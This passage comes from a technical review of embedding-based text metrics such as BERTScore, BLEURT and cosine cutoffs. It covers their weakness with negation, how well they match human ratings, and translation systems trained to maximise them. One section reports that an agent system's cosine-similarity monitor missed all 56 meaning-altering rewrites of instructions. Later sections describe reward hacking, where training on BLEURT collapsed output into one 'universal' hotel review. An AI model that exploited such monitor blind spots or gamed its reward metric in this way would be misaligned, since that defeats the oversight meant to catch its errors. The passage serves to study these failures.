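Each cell has only ten pairs, and most of the individual confidence intervals include chance. The best encoder's 0.90 has an interval from 0.73 to 1.00. One annotator labelled everything, and one language model generated the texts, which are short statements and instructions about software and medicine. The jump from 0.000 to a median above 0.7 is too large to be explained by the sample, but the exact figures for each encoder could easily change.

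### What is left of the claim about negation

In Blagec and colleagues' test, the reversals had high word overlap and the equivalent pairs had less. The same design made all of Frias's encoders look inverted, so Frias suggests that comparisons like this may be the source of the common belief that embeddings can't represent negation.

This is a good objection to the experiment, but it doesn't show that those encoders perform better than the results suggested. None of these studies tested them on matched pairs. Some pool word vectors without regard to order, much like the GloVe average that barely changed under negation in HEROS. Blagec and colleagues may have been right about these encoders, even if their comparison couldn't establish it.

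Some encoders separate reversals from paraphrases when word overlap is equal, so the claim that embeddings miss inferential meaning is wrong as a general statement. Other encoders fail to separate them, and HEROS suggests that training on NLI data explains much of the difference. One of Frias's nine configurations, the one used in a working system, scored 0.535 and 0.440, which is chance level.

Larger and newer encoders have improved unevenly. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested two encoders built from large language models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters. An encoder passed a trial only if it placed a sentence and its paraphrase closer to each other than either was to a third sentence, which reused the original's words with a different meaning. The encoders were almost perfect when the third sentence named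 a different entity, but did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as colour or size, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. A new name often changes a sentence's topic as well as its truth, so an encoder trained to recognise topics will place the two sentences further apart.

None of these matched tests covers BERTScore or BLEURT. BERTScore credits each repeated word directly, so one changed word is less able to outweigh the others than it is in a sentence encoder. This is consistent with the heavy weight on overlap for BERTScore in Kaster and colleagues' regression.

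### A fixed cutoff in use

An encoder that ranks reversals below paraphrases at equal word overlap can still fail as a check, because overlap varies in practice. Suppose one reference has a paraphrase at cosine 0.95 and a reversal at 0.90, and another has a paraphrase at 0.80 and a reversal at 0.75. The order is right within each reference, but any cutoff that accepts both paraphrases also accepts the first reversal. For this or a similar reason, *Sentence Smith* (2025), a method for generating such edited sentences, evaluates encoders by both the share of references with the right order and an AUROC that pools all the pairs.

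In Frias's data, the best cosine cutoffs for high-overlap and low-overlap pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, but software often uses a single cutoff for all pairs. An evaluator in LlamaIndex, a library for building applications on language models, accepts an answer when its cosine with a reference answer reaches 0.8. On Frias's pairs, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder. A filter in LangChain, a similar library, treats two documents as duplicates at a cosine of 0.95, and it discarded the disagreeing document in 20% to 90% of cases.

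Frias tried five cutoffs in current use with all nine configurations on both tasks. Balanced accuracy (the average of the share of good pairs accepted and the share of bad pairs rejected) had a median of 0.525, compared with 0.5 for chance, and never exceeded 0.700.

A check in a working system of AI agents (programs in which language models carry out tasks) compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between their embeddings falls below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it raised no alarm. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to an instruction to administer the drug, and its cosine similarity to the original was 0.9608.

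The check caught none of the 56 altered instructions, in large part because its cutoff of 0.60 was too low. The altered instructions all scored 0.832 or higher, and the check also passed all 15 faithful rewrites. Moving the cutoff would hardly have helped, though, since balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58 even when Frias tuned it on the test data.

The check also did worst on changes that are easy to overlook. When "must" was weakened to "should", AUROC was 0.000 on the first set of instructions and 0.125 on the second. It was 0.160 and 0.067 for changed quantities, and 0.433 and 0.442 for negations. These comparisons don't hold overlap fixed, so they measure how the check handles natural edits, not what the encoder can represent. They also cover only one system, whose encoder performed at chance in the matched test, and a better encoder might have scored higher.

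### Repairs that failed on new texts

Frias then tried to fix the check. With one of the two strongest encoders in place of the original, it scored 0.485 on the first set of instructions and 0.433 on the second, both below the chance level of 0.5. A rule that used both cosine similarity and word overlap scored 0.750 on the first set but only 0.533 on the second, which was written in a separate session with no access to the first set.

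The rule failed because the link between overlap and meaning had changed. Faithful rewrites in the first set had overlaps between 0.11 and 0.50, so high overlap suggested that a rewrite was unfaithful. In the second set, faithful rewrites had overlaps between 0.06 and 0.79. A correction for overlap has to assume how people paraphrase, which varies from writer to writer.

Style can mislead in the same way. Banerjee and Usbeck tested two learned methods for finding contradictions on two collections in which GPT-4 had written both the contradictions and the paraphrases. They hid each query from the learned part of the score by replacing it with the average of all queries. On the two collections, their own method kept 79% and 95% of its advantage over plain cosine, and the older SparseCL kept 28% and 63%. Much of the methods' apparent skill therefore came from recognising the style of generated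 contradictions. In their Wikipedia collection, each sentence contradicts one query and agrees with another, so a method cannot tell from the sentence's style which query it contradicts. Any encoder retrained on generated negations, like the one from Truong and colleagues, needs a test of that kind before its gains can be attributed to comparing meanings better.

Frias's third attempt replaced the cosine with an NLI model. The two main studies seem to disagree about how well this works. Chen and Eger's NLI metrics chose correctly in about 92% of cases, while Frias's NLI model had an AUROC of 0.831 on the first set of instructions and 0.533 on the second. The second set has only 30 altered instructions and 10 faithful ones, and the confidence interval for its AUROC runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so even the upper end is far below Chen and Eger's figure.

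The tasks differ in ways that could explain this. AUROC compares scores across different originals, while Chen and Eger compared two candidates for the same reference, which is easier. Chen and Eger's texts are statements, like the captions and claims that NLI models learn from. An instruction such as "withhold the study drug" is neither true nor false, so entailment applies to it only by extension. Some of Frias's changes also don't contradict the original. "You must stop" arguably entails "you should stop", so only checking whether the weaker version entails the original would catch the change.

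For translations and summaries, Chen and Eger's result is the better guide because it covers those kinds of text and uses thousands of items. But they generated their errors with simple rules and took most of their paraphrases from machine translation or PAWS. Frias's second set suggests that the 92% figure could be much lower with errors and paraphrases from another source.

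## Comparison with human judgements of real system output

Most researchers choose a metric by how closely its scores follow human ratings of real system output, not by how it handles constructed errors. BERTScore and BLEURT have often done well on this check. They can do so despite the failures above if errors that reverse the meaning are rare in the sample, because such errors then explain little of the variation in ratings.

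### How a metric can miss every contradiction and still correlate well

Take an invented sample of translations that people rate from 0 to 100. Ordinary faults, such as clumsy phrasing and wrong terms, spread the ratings with a standard deviation of 15 points. One translation in 100 also contradicts its source, which costs it 40 points. Now imagine a metric that measures the ordinary faults perfectly and doesn't react to contradictions at all. If the two kinds of fault occur independently, its correlation with the ratings is

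$$r = \sqrt{\frac{V_F}{V_F + V_C}} = \sqrt{\frac{15^2}{15^2 + 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 40^2}} = 0.97$$

where $V_F$ is the variance that ordinary faults cause and $V_C$ the variance that contradictions cause. If one translation in ten contained a contradiction, the correlation would fall to 0.78.

Real metrics are much noisier. Suppose random error lowers this metric's correlation with the ordinary faults to 0.6, close to BERTScore's correlation of 0.62 with human ratings in Chen and Eger's data. The metric's correlation with the ratings would then be 0.58. Deducting 40 points for every contradiction would raise that correlation to 0.61, a gain that could easily go undetected in a comparison on a few hundred sentences.

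On the same data, a perfect detector of contradictions that measures nothing else has a correlation of only 0.26. This may be part of why Chen and Eger's NLI metrics agreed poorly with human ratings of translations but did well on inserted errors.

Rating schemes can add to the problem. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes one scheme in which annotators mark each error in a translation, and the translation generally loses 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. If a dropped "not" counts as one major error and each awkward phrase as a minor one, a translation that reverses the source but is otherwise perfect gets −5, while an accurate translation with six awkward phrases gets −6. A metric that agreed perfectly with these scores would rank the reversed translation higher.

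A metric's correlation with human judgements also depends on the range of quality in the sample. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which word-counting metrics could identify poor systems but struggled to separate medium-quality output from good. A metric can therefore achieve a respectable correlation mostly by distinguishing terrible texts from decent ones.

### Dialogue and the single reference reply

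The static-embedding scores matched human judgements poorly even when the replies varied widely in quality. Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation came with five possible replies: a random line from elsewhere in the data, one from a keyword search, one from a neural retrieval model, one from a neural text generator, and one that a person wrote. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated every reply from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the conversation. Liu and colleagues dropped two who hardly agreed with the rest.

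They then compared the ratings with each metric's scores. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. BLEU-2 counts single words and word pairs.

| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Vector extrema | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Half the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

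No metric had a statistically significant correlation with human judgements on Ubuntu. With only 100 replies per collection, a measured correlation of 0.21 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.4. Even the top of that range is far below the agreement among people.

The same metrics showed differences between the reply systems with high statistical confidence. On a larger set of Ubuntu conversations, the embedding average was 0.650 for the neural retrieval model and 0.536 for one of the keyword searches, each with a margin of error of 0.003. Without the human ratings, a researcher could have taken this gap as solid evidence that the neural model gave better replies.

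In one of the Twitter examples, a user says they have never felt sadder and offers to explain why. In the reference reply, a friend says they have all day to listen and adds "youre welcome". The candidate reply is "i know, i 'm just so happy for you". People rated it poorly, but it scored highly on the embedding metrics, probably because "i" is so frequent and "happy" is close to "welcome" in the embedding space. Liu and colleagues conclude that these metrics measure whether a reply is on topic.

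An entailment test against the reference wouldn't fix this, as the film invitation example from the same paper shows. Accepting and declining are both good replies because the person hasn't yet indicated whether they want to go, so a reply shouldn't have to be equivalent to the reference. It does need to be consistent with what the same speaker has already said.

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment*, tried to test for this directly. They treated the conversation so far as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis, hoping to detect contradictions such as a chatbot saying it has three cats and later saying it has none. They generated 1.1 million training pairs from chats in which crowd workers played assigned characters. They labelled the real next turn as entailed, and random lines or stock replies such as "I don't know" as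 neutral. For contradictions, they combined random words from the conversation and added some genuine contradictions from an existing NLI dataset.

Five native English speakers rated replies in 150 dialogues from Reddit and 150 from film subtitles. A BERT model trained on the pairs matched labels derived from these ratings in 55% of the Reddit cases and 50% of the subtitle cases. Replies that the model labelled as entailed got the best ratings, but those labelled as contradictions were rated higher than those labelled as neutral. Raters disliked replies that wandered off topic, which the model tended to label as neutral.

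The strongest correlation in the paper came from a simpler score, the distance between the embeddings of a reply and the previous turn. The correlation was −0.40 on the subtitles and −0.29 on Reddit (negative because smaller distances went with higher ratings), while word-embedding scores against a reference never exceeded 0.21. Topic seems to account for much of the distance score's correlation as well. The reply "I don't have cats" would stay close to a question about cats even if the chatbot had already claimed to own three.

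This is weak evidence against entailment as a test of dialogue, because the training labels hardly represent entailment. "Why?" is a natural next turn, but no conversation entails it, and a jumble of words doesn't contradict anything. The model learned something closer to whether a line plausibly continues the conversation.

### The translation contests

Translation suits reference-based metrics better, since the source text determines most of what a correct candidate can convey. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly contest to find which metrics agree best with human ratings, and its data supplied the main evidence for both BERTScore and BLEURT. Zhang and colleagues validated BERTScore on translations from the 2016 to 2018 contests, and Sellam and colleagues reported that BLEURT achieved the best results to date on those from 2017 to 2019. Chen and Eger also found higher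 correlations for both metrics than for BLEU. A developer who wants one number for the overall quality of ordinary translations has had good reason to prefer BERTScore or BLEURT to metrics that count matching words.

Newer trained metrics follow BLEURT's basic approach with more ratings and larger models. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes a metric from Google Translate that adapts the open language model Gemma 3 to predict human scores and trains it on ratings from the 2015 to 2023 contests. COMET-22, an older and widely used trained metric, takes the source as input along with the reference and the candidate. Other entrants ask a large language model for a score.

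The 2025 contest covered 16 language pairs, with output from around 20 translation systems for each. The 48 evaluators included BERTScore but not BLEURT. In the table below, the segment column gives the share of comparisons between two translations of the same text in which the evaluator agreed with a human rater about which was better, or that they were tied. The system column measures agreement about which of two translation systems is better, allowing for how certain each comparison is. Guessing would give about 0.5 in the system column. Both columns are averages over the 14 language pairs with references.

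| Evaluator | Type | Sees the reference | Systems | Segments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YiSi-1 | contextual embeddings | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | shared character sequences | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | contextual embeddings | yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | shared word sequences | yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | trained on ratings | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | trained on ratings | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
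| TASER-Ref | reasoning model (o3) | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER-No-Ref | reasoning model (o3) | no | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| GPT-4.1 | language model as judge | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | language model as judge | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| Sentinel-cand | trained, sees only the translation | no | 0.572 | 0.494 |

Six years after its publication, BERTScore was in the third-best group of metrics for individual segments. Language models ranked systems best but were among the worst at ranking single translations.

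BERTScore's high rank is less of a success for embeddings than it looks, because it scored slightly below chrF, which only counts the character sequences that two texts share, and 0.01 above BLEU. Lavie and colleagues found the strength of the old metrics surprising, since trained metrics had led in recent years. They point to that year's material, which had long, deliberately difficult passages, an unusually wide range of languages, and fewer passages per language pair. They also found that some translation systems had been tuned to score well on automatic metrics. Without those systems, COMET-22 rose to 0.770 at system level, and BERTScore scored 0.764.

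Access to the reference explains part of the gap between BERTScore and the language-model judges. The two TASER entries use the same reasoning model, and the one with the reference did 0.05 better on segments. But BERTScore also depends on the quality of the reference. Its agreement with human judgements of systems was 0.15 lower for language pairs with poor references than for those with good ones.

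The contest's organisers included Sentinel-cand as a control because its only input is the translation, without the source or a reference. It can pick up bad grammar or an odd sentence, but it cannot detect when a fluent translation reverses the source's meaning. It still agreed with human raters on 49.4% of comparisons between segments, against 55.3% for BERTScore and 48.9% for GPT-4.1. A metric can therefore score well on this measure with very little checking of meaning. Sentinel-cand did much worse at comparing systems, where it was not far above guessing.

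Lavie and colleagues separately tested how well each evaluator identified translations that people had rated below 10 out of 100. They chose the cutoff that best identified these failures for each evaluator and reported F1, which balances the share of failures found against the share of false alarms. On translations into Serbian, where some systems had used the wrong script, BERTScore reached 50%, Claude 4 73% and a second human rater 86%. Claude 4 had the best average of all automatic evaluators over the six languages in this analysis, despite its poor ranking of ordinary segments, so identifying these failures and ranking other translations are evidently different tasks. These figures don't show which evaluator would detect a missing "not", since a wrong script isn't a contradiction.

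The 2026 contest added an emphasis on evaluating translations in context, according to WMT (2026). The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the findings paper under a title that gives its main conclusion, "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

Language-model judges also have a mixed record outside translation. In their review, Oliva and colleagues describe a comparison across several text-generation tasks in which these judges agreed with people better than older metrics did, but the correlations were still low to moderate and varied widely between methods. They also note that changing the prompt can change the score, even when the quality being judged stays the same.

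### Asking people only about factual consistency

One way around the rarity of contradictions is to have people judge consistency instead of overall quality. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, combined 11 datasets in which people had labelled each text as consistent or inconsistent with the material it was based on. The texts included summaries, dialogue replies and claims for fact-checking, as well as sentence pairs from PAWS. They scored each metric by its AUROC in separating consistent from inconsistent texts, so rewarding fluency did not improve a metric's score unless fluency happened to go with consistency.

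Large NLI models and methods based on question answering did best, ahead of BERTScore and BLEURT. A question-answering method writes questions about the generated text, looks for the answers in the source, and checks whether they match the text. The NLI and question-answering approaches were complementary, which suggests that they miss different errors.

The comparison puts the similarity metrics at a slight disadvantage because they were used to compare a generated text with its source. Even a perfect summary can match a long article poorly, while an NLI model can check only whether the article entails the summary. But the human labels measure a single property that an overall rating combines with others, and on that property the two kinds of metric rank in the opposite order from the one Chen and Eger found for translation ratings.

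### Radiology reports

A radiology report lists what the images show and what they don't, so omitting one "no" can make it describe a healthy lung as diseased. *Evaluating Progress in Automatic Chest X-Ray Radiology Report Generation* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023) compared automatic scores with radiologists' counts of the errors in generated reports. Two new scores, RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ, agreed with the radiologists better than the existing ones did. RadGraph F1 extracts clinical findings, body parts and the relations between them from the generated and reference reports and measures how many the reports share. RadCliQ combines several metrics in a formula fitted to the radiologists' error counts.

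BERTScore is part of RadCliQ, so it carries information about errors that matter to radiologists. But a count of errors has the same weakness as the translation ratings, because one reversed diagnosis can go unnoticed among several smaller mistakes. Oliva and colleagues cite a study of generated medical notes in which the results for word-based and embedding-based metrics also depended on the reference text used. These weaknesses become more serious when developers train report generators on such scores.

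### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers compare a candidate with a reference many times an hour. The pilot repeats each instruction, and the controller checks this repetition, called a readback, against the original. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023), a report on a large collection of recorded communications, cites estimates that between one in 100 and one in 16 communications may contain an error. Controllers handling en-route flights notice up to 90% of readback errors.

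*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 1,000 readbacks, each paired with its instruction. Of these, 700 contain a deliberately introduced error. For example, "climb FL250" (to 25,000 feet) might become "climb FL350", the callsign BAW123 might become BAW132, or "before ALPHA" might be dropped from an instruction to climb. The other 300 are correct, though 200 contain filler words or an unusual number format. A good checker has to ignore those harmless changes but catch a single wrong digit.

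Six language models judged 70.6% to 79.4% of the readbacks correctly without special instructions or training. Answering "wrong" every time would have scored 70%. GPT-4o-mini underestimated the danger in 45.9% of cases. Three small models reached 93% to 94.6% after further training on similar examples, but they still rated 6% to 8% of the readbacks as less dangerous than they were. Readbacks that omitted a condition, such as "before ALPHA", remained difficult to judge.

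In a second task, models had to extract details such as callsign, altitude and runway from 500 real instructions. The conventional score, an F1 over the extracted details, counts all kinds of detail equally. F1 does not use embeddings, but as with embedding-based metrics, harmless matches dilute the effect of a disastrous miss on the score.

To prevent this, Chang and colleagues asked 40 controllers from China, Singapore and India how serious an error in each kind of detail would be, and derived weights from the answers. Callsign, runway and altitude have a weight of 1, a radio frequency 0.4, and the name of the controller's station 0.2. They then replaced the average with a geometric mean. For an instruction whose details $i$ have weights $w_i$, with $m_i = 1$ for a correct detail and 0 for a missed one,

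$$\text{AR-Geo} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i \log(\epsilon + m_i)}{\sum_i w_i}\right), \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-5}$$

If the missed details carry a share $s$ of the total weight, an ordinary weighted average gives $1 - s$, whereas AR-Geo gives almost exactly $\epsilon^s$. In one example, a model confuses "Singapore ground" with "Singapore tower", and the weighted average is 0.92 while AR-Geo is 0.39. When the model instead gets the altitude wrong, the weighted average is still 0.68, but AR-Geo falls to 0.02.

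Controllers rated the acceptability of 200 of the models' outputs. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.44 with the conventional F1, 0.59 with the weighted average and 0.68 with AR-Geo. Most of the improvement therefore came from the change from F1 to the weighted average, and the geometric mean added the rest. When controllers chose between two outputs, AR-Geo matched 76% of their choices and the weighted average matched 64%. Unlike the raters in the translation contests, the controllers knew what an error could lead to, and a score that penalised dangerous errors more heavily matched their judgements better.

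The paper's main result is harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues report a "semantic-safety gap" because models score lower on AR-Geo than on F1. GPT-5.4, the best model in that comparison, scored 0.541 on AR-Geo and 0.737 on F1. But the geometric mean of a set of ones and near-zeros is always far below the ordinary average unless the details are all right or all wrong, so the formula itself produces much of the gap. The severity of the score also depends on the constant $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ were $10^{-3}$, the "ground" and "tower" mix-up would score about 0.58. They report that changing $\epsilon$ over four orders of magnitude left their results the same, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.

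Exact matching makes AR-Geo stricter than safety requires. The models often extracted the right heading but attached it to the neighbouring phrase (for example, "turn left heading 280" as one item), and AR-Geo counted this as a missing heading. Some of the failures it counts as dangerous are therefore differences in labelling.

Changes in the models' ranking are better evidence, because the scale of the score can't cause them. GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 on F1 (0.647 to 0.634) but much lower on AR-Geo (0.338 to 0.431).

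An earlier study from the same group, *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026), contains an even clearer case. It used about 1,000 transmissions from ground control at Singapore's Changi Airport, and its risk-weighted score was an ordinary weighted average with a penalty for misunderstanding the type of instruction. DeepSeek's chat model and GPT-5.1 had nearly the same conventional F1 (0.780 and 0.773), but their risk-weighted scores were 0.40 and 0.68, mainly because DeepSeek's model missed many more of the details that an instruction depends on.

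## Translation systems optimised for BERTScore and BLEURT

A developer evaluating a system looks at the score itself, and 0.85 looks respectable for a sound paraphrase. Training instead compares several outputs generated for the same input and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so only the differences in score matter.

In the ten-word example from earlier, a contradiction that swapped one word for its opposite scored 0.96, and a paraphrase with five synonyms scored 0.85. Suppose a translation system produces both for the same source sentence. Their mean is 0.905, and subtracting it gives

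$$0.96 - 0.905 = +0.055, \qquad 0.85 - 0.905 = -0.055$$

Training raises the probability of the output with the positive value and lowers the probability of the other. The system therefore becomes more likely to contradict the reference and less likely to paraphrase it.

Many recent translation systems use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which also divides by the spread of the scores. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, give the formula for output $k$ in a group of $G$:

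$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here the standard deviation is 0.055, so the contradiction gets +1 and the paraphrase −1. They would get the same values if the contradiction outscored the paraphrase by only 0.001. In larger groups, the size of a gap between scores matters, but only relative to the other gaps in the group.

Training can reinforce only what the translation system already produces, so a system that never drops a "not" will never be rewarded for dropping one. The harm a faulty score does therefore depends on the system as well as the metric.

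### Where each score has its maximum

An exact copy of the reference gets the highest possible BERTScore, because each token matches its counterpart in the reference with a cosine similarity of 1. A generator that fully maximised BERTScore would reproduce the reference, which is also the aim of ordinary training. The metric's errors are in how it ranks outputs that score below this maximum.

Those errors still affect training. If the system also produces an exact copy of the reference, the copy scores 1.00, the contradiction 0.96 and the paraphrase 0.85, with a mean of 0.937. Relative to that mean, the copy gets +0.063, the contradiction +0.023 and the paraphrase −0.087, so training still makes the contradiction more likely. The contradiction falls below the average only when the copy dominates the outputs. Correcting the reversed word raises the score by 0.04, while replacing five harmless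 synonyms with the reference's own words raises it by 0.15, so training rewards copying the wording almost four times as much as getting the meaning right.

BLEURT is a network trained to predict human ratings, and nothing in its formula guarantees that a copy of the reference gets the highest score. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) scored human translations against themselves with a version of BLEURT scaled from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.963. BLEURT learned from the kinds of text that people had rated, so its score for very different text could be almost anything.

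COMET-QE, a related metric, can score a wrong translation above a right one. Like BLEURT, it is trained on human ratings, but it compares the translation with the source and uses no reference. When He and colleagues submitted the untranslated source text as its own translation, the copied text averaged 0.126, against 0.114 for the human translations. On the same data, the version of COMET that also uses a reference ranked the two correctly, scoring the copied source at −0.079 and the human translations at 0.531.

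BERTScore and BLEURT call for different precautions. With BERTScore, the risk is a translation that differs from a correct one by only a word or two but changes the meaning. With BLEURT, a generator that searches long enough may also find high-scoring text that has nothing to do with the source.

### Minimum risk training with six metrics

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, looked for such failures by training translation systems on the metrics. They first trained ordinary systems to predict human translations word by word, between English and German, Chinese and Finnish in both directions. They then continued training each system with minimum risk training, which minimises

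$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x, y)} \sum_{\hat{y} \in C(x)} P(\hat{y} \mid x; \theta) \, \Delta(\hat{y}, y)$$

where $x$ is a source sentence, $y$ its reference, $C(x)$ a set of candidate translations from the system, $P$ the probability that the system with parameters $\theta$ gives each candidate, and $\Delta$ a loss that is large when the metric's score is low. They used 12 candidates per sentence. If the probabilities of the candidates sum to 1, each update pushes a candidate up or down in proportion to its probability times the difference between its score and the average. This is the same comparison as in the worked example, weighted by how likely each output already is.

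The six metrics were BLEU, BERTScore, BLEURT-20, COMET, UniTE (another metric trained on human ratings) and BARTScore, which measures how probable a language model finds one text given another. For each metric, Yan and colleagues found the point in training where it peaked and recorded how all six had changed since the start. The table shows the percentage changes after training on BERTScore and on BLEURT.

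| Direction | BERTScore as reward: BERTScore | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT as reward: BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–German | +0.7 | +0.7 | +4.6 | +15.0 | −100.0 | −435.0 |
| English–Chinese | +0.9 | +0.3 | +1.6 | +29.0 | −96.8 | −349.4 |
| English–Finnish | +0.4 | −0.7 | −0.1 | +2.2 | −51.2 | −8.0 |
| German–English | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | −1.3 | +2.6 |
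| Chinese–English | +0.8 | +0.4 | +6.1 | +1.7 | −7.1 | +12.0 |
| Finnish–English | +0.1 | −1.8 | +0.6 | +0.3 | −3.7 | +1.0 |

(COMET can fall by more than 100% because its scores can be negative.)

Training on BLEURT raised the BLEURT scores of the English–German and English–Chinese systems but ruined their translations, and it badly damaged the English–Finnish system. In the three directions into English, BLEU fell slightly and COMET rose, as one would expect if the systems had only moved away from the reference's wording.

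### One hotel review for every source sentence

The English–German system produced the same German text about a hotel for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. The text praises the hotel's location and helpful staff twice and contains the garbled word "hilfehilfsbereit". A version that differed by one capital letter appeared another 386 times, so the two versions together made up more than a third of the output.

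Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation because it scores well against any reference. The hotel review gets a BLEURT score of 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Freitag and colleagues got an average BLEURT score of 0.76 when they scored two independent human translations from English into German against each other, though they used a different test set and perhaps a slightly different version of BLEURT.

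BARTScore also had universal translations. One system trained to optimise it translated 141 different German sentences into the same output, "Mallorca!" repeated over and over.

Yan and colleagues attribute the hotel review to the English–German training corpus, which contains many hotel reviews. Sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable" recur in it with slight variations, so the system could easily produce one for any input. This explains why the system found a hotel review rather than some other text. They suggest that BLEURT gives these texts high scores because its own training data are skewed in a similar way, but this is more speculative, since they did not test it by retraining BLEURT on different data. For BARTScore, they blame the scoring method, which gives high probability to text that is easy to generate.

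BERTScore did much better, but the test was weak because the trained systems barely differed from the originals. BERTScore peaked after 50 to 300 training steps, compared with 5,750 for BLEURT on English–German, and never rose by even 1%. Yan and colleagues also measured damage as a fall in other automatic metrics, which, as they acknowledge, would miss any weakness the metrics share. A system that had begun to get dates wrong could have gone unnoticed, because a wrong date hardly changes BERTScore or BLEURT. The experiment therefore shows that training on BERTScore didn't produce gibberish, but it doesn't show whether such training produces more contradictions.

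### Keeping the training on course

Yan and colleagues tried two remedies on the English–German system. One mixes the reward with the ordinary loss for predicting the human translation word by word:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} + (1 - \lambda) \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}}$ is the minimum risk loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ the ordinary one. With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, the collapse disappeared, BLEU and BERTScore held steady, and the trained metrics rose.

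The other remedy combines two metrics into one reward. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET worked well, and the combination with COMET raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. Yan and colleagues measured the variety of the output by its entropy. The system trained on BLEURT alone had an entropy of 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. With either combination, the entropy was 11.55 bits, equivalent to 3,003 equally common sentences.

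The researchers had expected word-level information, such as BERTScore's matches, to keep training from going wrong. But combining BLEURT with COMET also worked, although neither matches individual words. This is probably because a text that fools one of these trained metrics seldom fools the other. If so, combining metrics will help much less with errors that all of them penalise too lightly, such as wrong numbers.

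### BLEURT as a reward for translation into English

An earlier experiment had found BLEURT to be a usable reward. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, trained systems that translate German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. For each source sentence, their method takes ten candidates, finds the one with the highest BLEURT score, $Y^+$, and the one with the lowest, $Y^-$, and minimises

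$$\max\big(0, \; m - s(Y^+) + s(Y^-)\big), \qquad m = \alpha \big(R(Y^+) - R(Y^-)\big)$$

where $s$ is the translation system's own score for a candidate, $R$ is BLEURT and $\alpha$ is a constant. The system must score the best candidate above the worst by a margin that grows with the gap in BLEURT. Pushing down only the worst candidate made training more stable, because a decent translation in the middle of the ranking was no longer at risk.

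Training on BLEURT raised BLEURT scores by between 11% and 80%. BLEU fell in three of the four languages, with the largest drop in Japanese, from 28.8 to 20.8. Shu and colleagues then asked crowd workers to compare the BLEURT-trained German, Russian and Japanese systems with the original systems. The BLEURT-trained systems won 23% of comparisons and lost 17% on how much of the content the translation kept. They won 24% and lost 22% on whether the meaning was right, and won as many as they lost on fluency.

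Shu and colleagues take this as evidence of better translations, but it comes from at most 150 comparisons, and even the difference between 23% and 17% could easily be chance. Few of the workers could read the source, so they judged mainly by the reference. The results do rule out a collapse like the one in the hotel review.

The results were more encouraging when Shu and colleagues examined 40 translations on which BLEURT and BLEU strongly disagreed. They judged 25 better than the original system's output, 10 about the same and 5 worse. In one, "modern scientific breakthroughs" became "the latest scientific breakthroughs", which is closer to the reference's "recent scientific achievements". They also noticed odd scores around rare words. In a constructed example about a basketball coach, changing only a player's surname in an already faulty translation changed the BLEURT score considerably.

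Shu and colleagues tested only systems that translate into English and, like Yan and colleagues, found no collapse in that direction. Neither study supports using BLEURT alone to train a system that translates out of English.

### Choosing among finished translations

A metric can also improve a system's output without changing the system. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the system produces many translations of a sentence, and the metric scores each one against all the others as if they were references. The one with the highest average wins:

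$$h^* = \underset{h \in H}{\arg\max} \; \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{y \in H} u(h, y)$$

where $H$ is the set of translations and $u$ is the metric. This is a milder form of optimisation than training, because it can choose only from what the system already wrote, and a translation unlike all the others gets a low average unless the metric is badly wrong.

Freitag and colleagues generated 1,000 translations of each sentence, used several metrics to choose among them, and had professional translators mark the errors in the chosen translations. They compared the results with those of beam search, the standard method, which looks for the translation to which the system assigns the highest probability. Lower error scores are better.

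| Translation chosen by | English–German | German–English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search | 2.03 | 0.35 |
| BLEU | 1.86 | 0.32 |
| chrF | 2.14 | 0.38 |
| YiSi | 2.45 | 0.31 |
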